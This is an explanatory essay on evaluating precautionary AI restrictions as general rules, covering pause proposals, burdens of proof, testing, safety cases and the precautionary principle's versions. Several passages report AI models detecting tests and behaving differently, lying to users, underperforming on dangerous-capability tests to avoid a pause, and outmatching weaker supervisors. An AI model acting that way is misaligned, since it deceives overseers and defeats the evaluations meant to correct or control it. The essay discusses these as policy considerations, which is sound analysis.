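# Judging precautionary rules for AI as general policies

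## What does it mean to judge an AI restriction as a general rule?

A precautionary rule restricts an activity before anyone has established that it causes harm. Since the 1980s, governments have written such rules into international agreements on subjects from ozone-depleting chemicals to climate change, as the philosopher Daniel Steel recounts in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer candidate for such rules. Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers against data until the program performs well, and they cannot tell from those numbers everything the model will do. Some people therefore want governments to stop or delay the training of certain models until there is better evidence that they are safe.

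Arguments about AI restrictions usually concern whether to restrict one system now because of one danger. But once a restriction is adopted, it also governs other systems, and other officials apply it. Case-by-case reasoning means deciding on a restriction by the expected (probability-weighted) results of that decision alone, while rule-level evaluation means judging it by the expected results of applying the same rule to every case it covers. The difference between the two methods is clearest for the strict halting rule, "halt whenever safety cannot be proven", which covers a very wide range of cases.

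### One application to train a model

A regulator may have to decide whether a company can train a new model that nobody can prove safe. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that even developers often find it hard to predict how models acquire new capabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises the same report as saying that developers cannot guarantee that harmful behaviour will not appear in future systems.

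The regulator can make an estimate without proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training the model brings benefits worth 100 units and carries a 0.5% chance of harm worth 10,000. The expected harm is 50, so a regulator who looks at this case alone allows the training. If the chance of harm is 2%, the expected harm is 200 and the regulator forbids it. The decision depends on the estimate, which is the weak point of the method. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, points out that it is very hard to make such a judgment about AI with confidence, because the benefits are large but unknown and the harms are uncertain and possibly catastrophic.

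Suppose the same regulator applies the strict halting rule. The company has no proof of safety, so the regulator refuses at both 2% and 0.5%. The regulator, or the legislature that wrote the rule, then has to look beyond whether refusal is right for this model and ask what happens when officials give the same answer to next year's model, to a small firm's weather-forecasting model, and to every other activity the wording covers.

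The standard illustration of this shift in moral philosophy comes from *Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955). A son asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks instead why people put other people in jail at all, the father answers that it protects the public. Neither answer works for the other question, since protecting the public, for example, does not explain why J went to jail rather than somebody else.

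In *The Trouble with Cases*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser (2010) make the same distinction between actions and policies in public policy. A police officer who stops one driver doing 47 miles per hour is taking an action, while a requirement that all officers stop everyone driving over 40 is a policy. They observe that the best speed limit suits neither the best driver nor the worst. Whoever sets it needs to know the whole range of drivers on the road and how they will respond to the limit.

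### The parts of a restriction

Philosophers who study precaution commonly divide a rule into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Steel credits this scheme to earlier work by Per Sandin and Neil Manson. A rule for AI needs a slightly finer division, because much of the disagreement is over who must prove what and when a halt ends.

| Part | What it settles | In the strict halting rule |
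|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that brings the restriction into force | Nobody has proven the activity safe |
| Burden of proof | Which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive | The side that wants to go ahead |
| Standard of proof | How strong the evidence must be | Proof; read literally, certainty |
| Required action | What people must do while the restriction holds | Stop |
| Release condition | What must happen before the restriction lifts | Somebody proves the activity safe |
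| Scope | Which activities, actors and places the rule covers | Anything at all, unless the drafter adds a limit |

The rule imposes a halt when proof is missing and lifts it only when someone supplies that proof. If nobody ever can, the halt is permanent, even if it was meant to be temporary.

Courts need a burden of proof because they must decide cases even when the evidence is inconclusive. The burden determines who bears the consequences of an unproven fact, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains. Many proposals for regulating AI place that burden on the companies that build the models. The common reasoning, according to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), is that those companies know more about their models than regulators do. Another argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes to Alessandra Arcuri,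 is that a company that must show safety has a reason to investigate, while one whose products are presumed safe may prefer not to find out.

Shifting the burden of proof does not determine how much proof is required. Criminal prosecutors bear the burden, for example, but they can win a conviction without proving guilt with certainty. The same encyclopedia entry treats it as a misconception that defenders of precaution want absolute proof of safety. Most of them want the person who proposes an activity to supply evidence that meets some threshold. The strict halting rule, read literally, is therefore harsher than much of the tradition it resembles.

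Two rules with nearly the same standard of proof can block very different numbers of actions if they differ in scope. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, asks whoever proposes a risky action to show with near-certainty that it is safe, a standard close to that of the strict halting rule. But he would apply this standard only where the possible harm is systemic and could end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction.

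Some writers on AI regulation use "rule" more narrowly. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast specific rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing a model for dangerous capabilities, with broad principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure. For rule-level evaluation, both count as rules because both govern many cases. The difference is that a vague principle leaves officials to decide more of the standard of proof.

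### False alarms and misses

A regulator who cannot be certain will sometimes restrict something that would have been safe, which is a false alarm, or permit something that proves harmful, which is a miss. A smoke detector makes the same errors when it goes off over burnt toast or fails to go off during a fire.

These errors seldom cost the same. The physician Randolph Nesse worked out when a cheap protective response is worth making, with an animal that hears a noise which may be a lion. In Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, fleeing costs 100 calories whether or not the lion is there, and staying put when it is there costs 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds the cost of the response divided by the cost of the danger:

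p > 100 / 10,000 = 1%

At exactly that threshold, 99 out of 100 flights are false alarms, yet the animal is still behaving as well as it can. The imagined regulator faces the same ratio, which is why the answer was yes at 0.5% and no at 2%. A restriction is therefore not a mistake just because most of what it stops is harmless.

The comparison is limited because Nesse's formula takes the burden of a response as given, while in a household that burden depends on how often the alarm goes off. One false alarm takes a minute of somebody's evening, but frequent false alarms dull people's response to real ones, as *An Online Anomaly Detection Approach for Fault Detection on Fire Alarm Systems* notes. That damage can't be attributed to any single false alarm, so it appears only when someone evaluates the detector's rule for when to sound across years of use. A sensitive setting also doesn't guarantee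 protection. The same study cites a 2021 report by the US National Fire Protection Association in which alarms failed in 16% of home fires.

A regulator's error is also easier to detect when it permits a harmful product than when it blocks a safe one. Victims and investigators eventually make the harm known, but nobody sees what the blocked product would have done. Any estimate of how often a rule goes wrong has to allow for this difference, or it will include the harmful products that were permitted and omit the safe ones that were blocked.

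### Three meanings of "many cases"

People who say a restriction should hold up "as a general rule" may mean any of three things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Judging an AI restriction as a general rule may mean judging it across many technologies. The strict halting rule would then have to give tolerable results for drugs, pesticides, reactors and genetically modified crops as well as for AI, and the relevant evidence would be the history of what regulators stopped, what they let through, and what followed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives asbestos as a standard example. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved the link with lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Some defenders of precaution treat a series of such cases as inductive evidence that ordinary regulation waits too long. Anyone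 drawing that inference must also count the warnings that came to nothing, and it applies to AI only if AI belongs in the same reference class, meaning the group of past cases used to estimate the odds in a new one.

Judging a restriction as a general rule can also mean judging it across many AI systems, one after another. A rule adopted for this year's model will also govern its successors, so the useful evidence consists of test results, records of accidents with earlier models, and forecasts of how quickly abilities and safeguards improve. This evidence is more directly relevant than the history of asbestos, but it goes out of date quickly. Twenty harmless models give little reason to trust the next one if it can do something the others could not, and even less if it can recognise a test. The rules themselves may also become outdated. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and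 AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that frameworks designed for older "big data" systems suit large language models badly. It proposes regulating specific applications instead of creating one overarching regime. That approach is narrower than the strict halting rule, though a regulation for medical chatbots, for example, would still cover all of them.

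The remaining sense is that many decision-makers, in different countries and agencies, would apply the same words. Some would be careful, some careless, and some keen to protect a favoured company. The relevant evidence is how agencies behave when they have the power to order a halt, and how many developers obey. Partial compliance, where some of those a rule addresses do not follow it, can change a restriction's results even if its wording is excellent.

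Rawls made the best-known argument of this kind. Critics of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results for everyone, had objected that it would approve of hanging an innocent man if that stopped a crime wave. Rawls replied by asking who would have the authority to do it. He imagined an institution, "telishment", in which senior officials may frame an innocent person whenever they think society would benefit. Such an institution would be dangerous because nobody could check the officials, and citizens would never know whether a convict was guilty. Framing someone might look useful in a single case, but it would be a terrible policy. For AI, the argument counts equally against giving officials unchecked power to halt whatever alarms them and against letting them approve whatever they find promising without any check.

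A rule can be narrow in one of these senses and broad in another. European Union law requires each EU measure to be suitable for its aim, necessary, and not excessively burdensome. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and Aguirre, 2026) applies this test to the evaluations that providers of general-purpose AI models must carry out under the EU's AI Act. This requirement covers one technology and many providers, so judging it falls between judging a single model and judging a rule for all technologies.

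### How the method can change the verdict

Repeating a decision does not by itself change whether it is worthwhile. In the invented example, a permission with a 0.5% chance of harm is worth 50 units on balance, so twenty of them that don't affect one another are worth 1,000. Judging the general rule gives a different answer only if something about the cases or the people involved means that the values of the individual permissions can't simply be added.

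One reason to judge a restriction as a general rule is that some effects are too small to notice in a single decision. Steel gives the example of giving a surgical patient antibiotics as a precaution. For one patient, the drug lowers the risk of infection and adds almost nothing to the spread of resistant bacteria. If all such patients receive it, resistance becomes a serious harm, and the same decision rule may recommend against the drug. Steel notes that every decision rule faces this difficulty, so it isn't a particular objection to precaution. With AI, looking at single decisions can hide the effects of both permitting and refusing, because one permission adds little to the pressure on rival companies to hurry and one refusal has little effect on where the industry chooses to work.

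The case that prompts a rule may also be unrepresentative of the cases the rule will cover. Schauer and Zeckhauser compare lawmakers to someone who has just heard of a death from a rattlesnake bite and overestimates how common such deaths are relative to deaths from bee stings. Vivid cases get attention because they are unusual. If a frightening model prompts the strict halting rule, regulators may assume that most of the models it stops will be frightening, when most are harmless. A wider survey would support a less strict rule. A regulator impressed by one promising medical model from a conscientious laboratory may make the opposite mistake and adopt a lenient standard that less scrupulous developers then use. Schauer and Zeckhauser also accept, however, that over-regulating the average case is sometimes the best or only way to control rare events with grave consequences.

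Schauer (2005), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argued that judges are biased by the particular dispute before them when they make general law. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, found his account of the bias very persuasive but his overall assessment of judge-made law perhaps too severe. Judging rules does not require an unusual moral theory. Rule consequentialism supports it, since it holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected results. But most philosophers who judge each act by its consequences also advise people to decide by rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003).

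A harder problem is deciding which rule a restriction belongs to. Schauer and Zeckhauser give the example of a court that rules against a restaurant chain for making its franchisees buy napkins and cleaning products from the chain. The ruling might cover only non-food products in the food industry, all such arrangements in the food industry, or all such arrangements in any industry. Someone who wants to halt one AI model can likewise object that they never proposed halting everything of unproven safety. That objection is fair if they gave a narrower reason. But if their only reason was that nobody had proven the model safe, the same reason applies to a new battery or a new crop, and they must either accept those halts too or explain why the model is different.

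## What do current proposals require before AI work may go on?

Almost no detailed proposal uses the strict halting rule unchanged. The campaigners, legislators and researchers who want to stop some AI work have mostly limited the rule to certain systems or replaced proof with a looser standard. Their opponents would by default let work continue until someone shows that it does harm.

### The proposals, read as rules

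In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". The ban would apply to any attempt to build such a system, so nobody would have to show that a particular model is dangerous. The signatories do not specify what share of scientists must agree or who would count them. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer and former minister Lord Hunt of Kings Heath adopts the same two conditions but asks for beneficial applications to continue.

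*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would turn this demand into law. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

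Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. They set the limit low because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They would keep the halt "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges", which they think could take decades. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it.

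The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause. According to their summary, the ban covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that somebody could easily modify to do so, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban sets no conditions for lifting it, so evidence of safety would not end it.

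The ban also covers systems with "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six listed traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including deceiving people and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

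Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the precursor ban would outlaw the leading laboratories' present models, because the bill's sponsors described today's systems as able to automate research into smarter AI. The deception trait raises the same problem, since Scher and colleagues report that current models lie to users despite developers' best efforts to prevent it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, but it leaves open which systems the precursor ban covers.

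*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports, from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, that the pause would apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The government could therefore end the pause by hiring people and writing rules, even if no one had learned anything new about AI. The department would have to consider how much evidence is enough later, when it decides on charters.

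Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. People who worry about AI also disagree about the ban and the pause. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

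An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would bar anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passed laws that establish federal review of AI products before release, prevent job displacement, and ensure that new data centres create union jobs without raising electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. A company could not meet these conditions itself, even by proving its models safe.

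AI safety researchers have also debated a conditional pause, which would start only when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability in standard tests. For example, a regulator might trigger the pause when a model can complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and keep itself running, with 80% reliability. Work continues unless testers find this ability, so the burden of proof starts with them. If they find it, the developer must supply enough evidence that the risk will not materialise. Several companies have promised something similar. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, accuses Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of not backing up those promises.

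Supporters of a conditional pause say it lets safety researchers study stronger models and stops work when the danger is easier to see. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, so the danger may already exist when the pause begins. The pause also fails to trigger if a model detects the test and performs below its ability.

The opposite default is permissionless innovation, a phrase that the policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised in a 2014 book of that name. Thierer would allow people to experiment with new technology unless there is a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2019), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, defends a similar "innovation principle". Under this principle, governments would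 regulate only where the possible harm is more than minor and where markets, courts and existing law are unlikely to deal with it. Castro and McLaughlin accept a demand for proof of safety for nuclear power, because a mistake there can be catastrophic. They therefore disagree with the treaty's supporters partly about whether AI could cause a catastrophe of that kind.

| Proposal | Trigger | Burden and standard | Scope | Release condition |
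|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Attempt to build superintelligence | Those who want to build it; scientific consensus | Superintelligence | Consensus on safety, and public support |
| Draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Those who want to resume; alignment solved | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Critical alignment problems solved |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Human-level ability across many tasks, or a precursor trait | No evidence suffices | Any such system | None |
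| Sanders-Casar pause | Training at or above 10²⁵ operations | Government must set up its regulator | Advanced AI | Department staffed and rules set |
| Data centre moratorium | Enactment of the bill | Congress must pass the listed laws | AI data centres | A law that expressly ends it |
| Conditional pause | Dangerous ability in a test | Testers first, then the developer; sufficient evidence | Further gains in ability | Evidence that the risk will not materialise |
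| Permissionless innovation | Strong case for serious harm | Whoever wants a restriction | The harmful use | Depends on the restriction |

The limits on training compute alone lead to different results. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is five times the treaty's limit and half the bill's, so the treaty would have stopped it and the bill's pause would not have. None of the proposals specifies what probability of disaster would be low enough, and kinds of evidence differ greatly in whether they could ever provide such a figure.

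### Mathematical proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that powerful AI should run only with a mathematical proof that it meets requirements people have written down. An AI would write the program and search for the proof, and a simple checking program would then verify it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, so people could rely on a proof from a machine they do not trust. It is hard to prove things about a large neural network, so Tegmark and Omohundro would use AI tools to extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Specially designed chips would run only programs that had a valid proof.

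Engineers have already proved that some software behaves as specified. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that about 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system met their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years and assumed that the hardware worked as described. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of small neural networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. For example, certain networks never report a clear path when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern language model.

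Some critics argue that computer science rules out requiring proof that AI systems are safe. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, imagine a checker that can tell whether any given program will harm people. A program could run another program to its end and then do harm, so the checker would have to know whether that other program ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program. The result is correct, but a regulator doesn't have to judge every program. It can reject any program submitted without a proof and leave developers to write programs they can prove safe.

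The mathematician Andrew Dickson raises a more damaging objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about a mathematical description, so its guarantee holds in the world only as far as that description is accurate. "The plane does not report a clear path" is easy to write as a formula, but "the system does not help anyone make a dangerous virus" would require a model of what arbitrary genetic sequences do inside the human body, which nobody has.

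*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) accepts that any guarantee needs a model of the world, a specification and a verifier. Some of the guarantees it considers are upper limits on the probability of harm rather than outright proofs. Better theorem-proving by AI makes proofs easier to find, but it does not show whether the model of the world is accurate. It therefore seems possible to prove that software confines an AI model or that a chip enforces a limit, but not that a general-purpose model is safe in all its uses.

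### Testing

Statistical evidence can support a claim about risk without any account of how the system works. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester needs to run enough trials that a system with that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. For small p, this takes about 3/p trials without a failure, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 trials and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

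In 2018 four Minnesota legislators proposed to ban self-driving cars until somebody proved them safe, as Castro and McLaughlin recount. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016) calculates how much driving a statistical proof would require. In 2013 crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars had a fatal crash, the demonstration would take even longer.

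Language models are easier to test in one respect, since a developer can run millions of conversations in parallel. But the formula assumes that the trials resemble real use. Testers cannot sample next year's users, or situations in which the model controls far more than it does in the laboratory. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, trials without failures are also weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Testing can show that a medical chatbot seldom names the wrong dose, but it cannot show that the probability of an accident nobody could survive is below one in a million, because the conditions that would cause one may never appear in the test.

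### Scientific agreement and public support

Expert consensus is a way of judging evidence, so it depends on the proofs, tests and theories the experts have. It has the advantage of not requiring any single method. The condition in the Statement could be met in principle, though researchers are a long way from it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines outperformed people at every task. Even if all of those respondents lowered their estimates to 5%, few people would say the experts agreed that the technology was safe.

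Whoever organises the count could decide the result by choosing whom to survey and how much agreement to require. A survey limited to employees of AI companies might find agreement sooner than one that included their critics, and requiring near-unanimity would give a small minority a veto.

Public support is a separate condition from scientific consensus. Castro and McLaughlin describe the scientific consensus on the safety of genetically modified crops as virtually unanimous, yet several countries kept bans on growing or importing them. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2015, 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science said such foods were safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. Under a rule modelled on the Statement, those crops would have met the scientific condition and failed the public one. Supporters of the Statement may think this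 is the right outcome for a decision that affects everybody. But then the rule is partly about consent, and more safety research might not end it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator breaks the claim that the platform is safe to run into smaller claims about leaks, fires and escape routes, attaches evidence to each, and submits the argument to a regulator who looks for gaps. A safety case can combine proofs, test results, calculations and expert judgment.

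In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) write that a developer of advanced AI could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from doing so, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. The developer could also rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust.

The argument from inability is the most straightforward. To show that a model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon, for example, a developer would list the steps such a project takes, test the model on the hardest ones, and leave a margin for users who get more out of it than the testers did. The argument fails once the model passes those tests. The developer then has to rely on controls or on the model's good behaviour, and evidence of good behaviour is weak if the model can recognise tests, because it may behave differently outside them.

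A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and missed the dangers that caused the fire. A release condition of "an acceptable safety case" can clearly be met, but whether it protects anyone depends on how carefully the reviewer examines the case.

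### How other industries define "safe enough"

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require that any failure that would probably destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived the figure from past accidents. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and shared the total among them:

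10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

No test could confirm that number directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers combine failure rates for individual parts and argue that two or three independent failures would have to coincide. For software, they follow standards for how carefully developers must write and check it, rather than assigning a failure rate. The calculation also depends on its assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counteract a faulty activation of the 737 MAX's flight control software, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

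In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of dying of cancer. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the Commission's staff work with engineering targets, including damage to a reactor core no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years. The worldwide rate has been higher, at one in 4,000, with five cores damaged at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, although this record includes designs that the Commission never licensed.

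Regulators set no general limit on the acceptable risk of a medicine, because they weigh its harm against its benefit. They can approve a toxic cancer drug but would reject a headache pill with the same side effects. They do set numerical standards for the evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration has traditionally asked for two controlled trials, each with a result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the drug did nothing. International guidelines from 1994 say that about 1,500 people should take a drug for a long-term, non-life-threatening condition before it is approved. By the 3/p formula, if none of 1,500 people has a given side effect, that rules out a rate above one in 500. A side effect that affects one person in 5,000 would be absent from about three out of four such groups. Regulators accept this, keep monitoring the drug after approval, and can withdraw it.

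These industries put the burden of proof on the company, as the strict halting rule does, but aircraft, reactors and drugs still get approved because the standards permit some risk. Scher and colleagues use the same comparison to argue for a halt, since regulators routinely act against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction. They are right about the size of that gap, but a risk target like aviation's requires a reasonably complete list of the ways the system can fail, and nobody has one for advanced AI.

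Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton later put the limit they had accepted at about three in a million. They could do the calculation because they understood the reactions involved. Engels and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Tegmark, tried something comparable for AI in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They used four games to model a weaker system supervising a much stronger one, and in the best of them the supervisor succeeded only about half the time. The games are too simplified for the result to estimate the real danger, but they show what a calculation would look like and how far models of this kind are from the confidence Compton described.

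### Is "until proven safe" a permanent ban?

Critics of the strict halting rule can argue that it amounts to a ban, because nobody can be certain that a real-world activity will never cause harm. If "proven" means "certain", the argument succeeds, but it applies equally to aspirin and bicycles because it does not depend on any special feature of AI.

Defenders can reply that people rarely use the word that way, in criminal courts or elsewhere. In a 1980 case about workplace exposure to benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four members of the US Supreme Court that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". He suggested that a reasonable person would not worry about a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water, but might well see a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour as significant. On this reading, the halting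 rule needs a number, or at least a description of the evidence that would be enough. The invented regulator from the previous section, who weighs 100 units of benefit against 10,000 of harm, could ask for good evidence that the chance of disaster is below 1%, which would still allow many models.

The reply works only if its supporters say what would satisfy them. Someone who wants a halt "until AI is safe" but cannot describe any result that would change their mind is asking for a ban. Scher and colleagues give a broad condition, solving the alignment problem, though people will disagree about whether a given piece of research has solved it. They expect that this may take decades. That doesn't make the halt permanent, but people living under it might not notice much difference, and a fair estimate of its downsides has to cover the whole period.

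A rule can also prevent people from collecting the evidence it requires. If researchers may not train models above a certain size, they cannot test such models and have to infer their behavior from smaller ones. A defender of the treaty can answer that researchers can still study the many alignment problems that already appear in existing models. This answer is good for problems that grow steadily with size but weaker for problems that begin only when a model becomes able to deceive its testers. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest problems to appear only at advanced levels of ability. They also think humanity could not recover from a failure at those levels, so they see the missing evidence as a reason to wait.

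Even a reachable standard needs someone to decide whether a developer has met it. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, and a company whose drug is rejected can find out why and try again. The terms of the Sanders-Casar pause that Stan reported include no comparable deadline. If Congress left the new department short of staff, the pause would continue no matter how safe the models had become.

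## What does the precautionary principle demand, and is it consistent?

Many opponents of AI restrictions, including Castro and McLaughlin, blame the precautionary principle for those restrictions. The name covers a family of principles that allow or require protective action before scientists have established harm. A 2004 academic count found at least 19 definitions. Some require very little and others would stop almost everything, so an objection that succeeds against one version may fail against another.

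### How the principle spread

Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 let authorities restrict or ban an activity that posed a risk of harm, without showing that the harm would occur, as long as the risk was not too remote. West Germany's clean air law of 1970 upheld the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats both laws as early examples of the precautionary principle. During the 1970s the West German government used the idea in its planning against acid rain and North Sea pollution.

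In 1987, ministers from the North Sea countries adopted a precautionary approach at a meeting in London. They accepted that protecting the sea from the most dangerous substances might require controls before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had linked those substances to damage.

Governments agreed on the best-known wording of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of "full scientific certainty" to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. According to Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, more states have accepted this wording than any other, and they include sceptical ones such as the United States. Also in 1992, the Maastricht Treaty based European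 Union environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and signed a more demanding statement. They wrote that people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

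The European Commission explained in 2000 how its officials should use the precautionary principle. They may use it only after they have identified possible harmful effects and a scientific evaluation has left the size of the risk uncertain. They must consider the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and doing nothing can be the right response. Any measure they take must be proportionate and open to review, and must not aim at zero risk. Critics complain that the Commission never defined the principle or specified how much evidence should trigger it.

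### Weak, strong and super-strong versions

| Version | When it applies | What it requires | What would let the activity go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio, 1992) | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | No delaying cost-effective measures for lack of certainty | Not specified |
| Strong (Wingspread, 1998) | Threat of harm to health or the environment | Some precautionary measure | Evidence from the proponent, of unspecified strength |
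| Super-strong (Blackwelder, 2002) | Uncertain risk of significant damage | Preventing the activity | Evidence that the damage will not occur |
| Strict halting rule | Nobody has proven the activity safe | A halt | Proof of safety |

The super-strong wording comes from Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth in the United States. He told a Senate committee in 2002 that officials should prevent such activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

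The strict halting rule matches only this version. The Rio wording removes one excuse for delay but never requires a halt. Under the Wingspread statement, a warning label or a limited trial could count as a precautionary measure, and a company might meet its burden of proof with evidence well short of certainty. The Commission's instructions exclude the strict halting rule because demanding proof of safety aims at zero risk. The rule is broader than even Blackwelder's version, which applies only when there is some risk of significant damage.

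The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, provides that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". But this provision applies only to activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature, so it would not stop a company from training a small weather-forecasting model.

Critics often argue that the weak versions are trivial and the strong ones incoherent, which Steel calls the dilemma objection. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues both points. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he calls the weak versions unobjectionable, since people buckle their seatbelts and buy smoke detectors without being certain of a crash or a fire.

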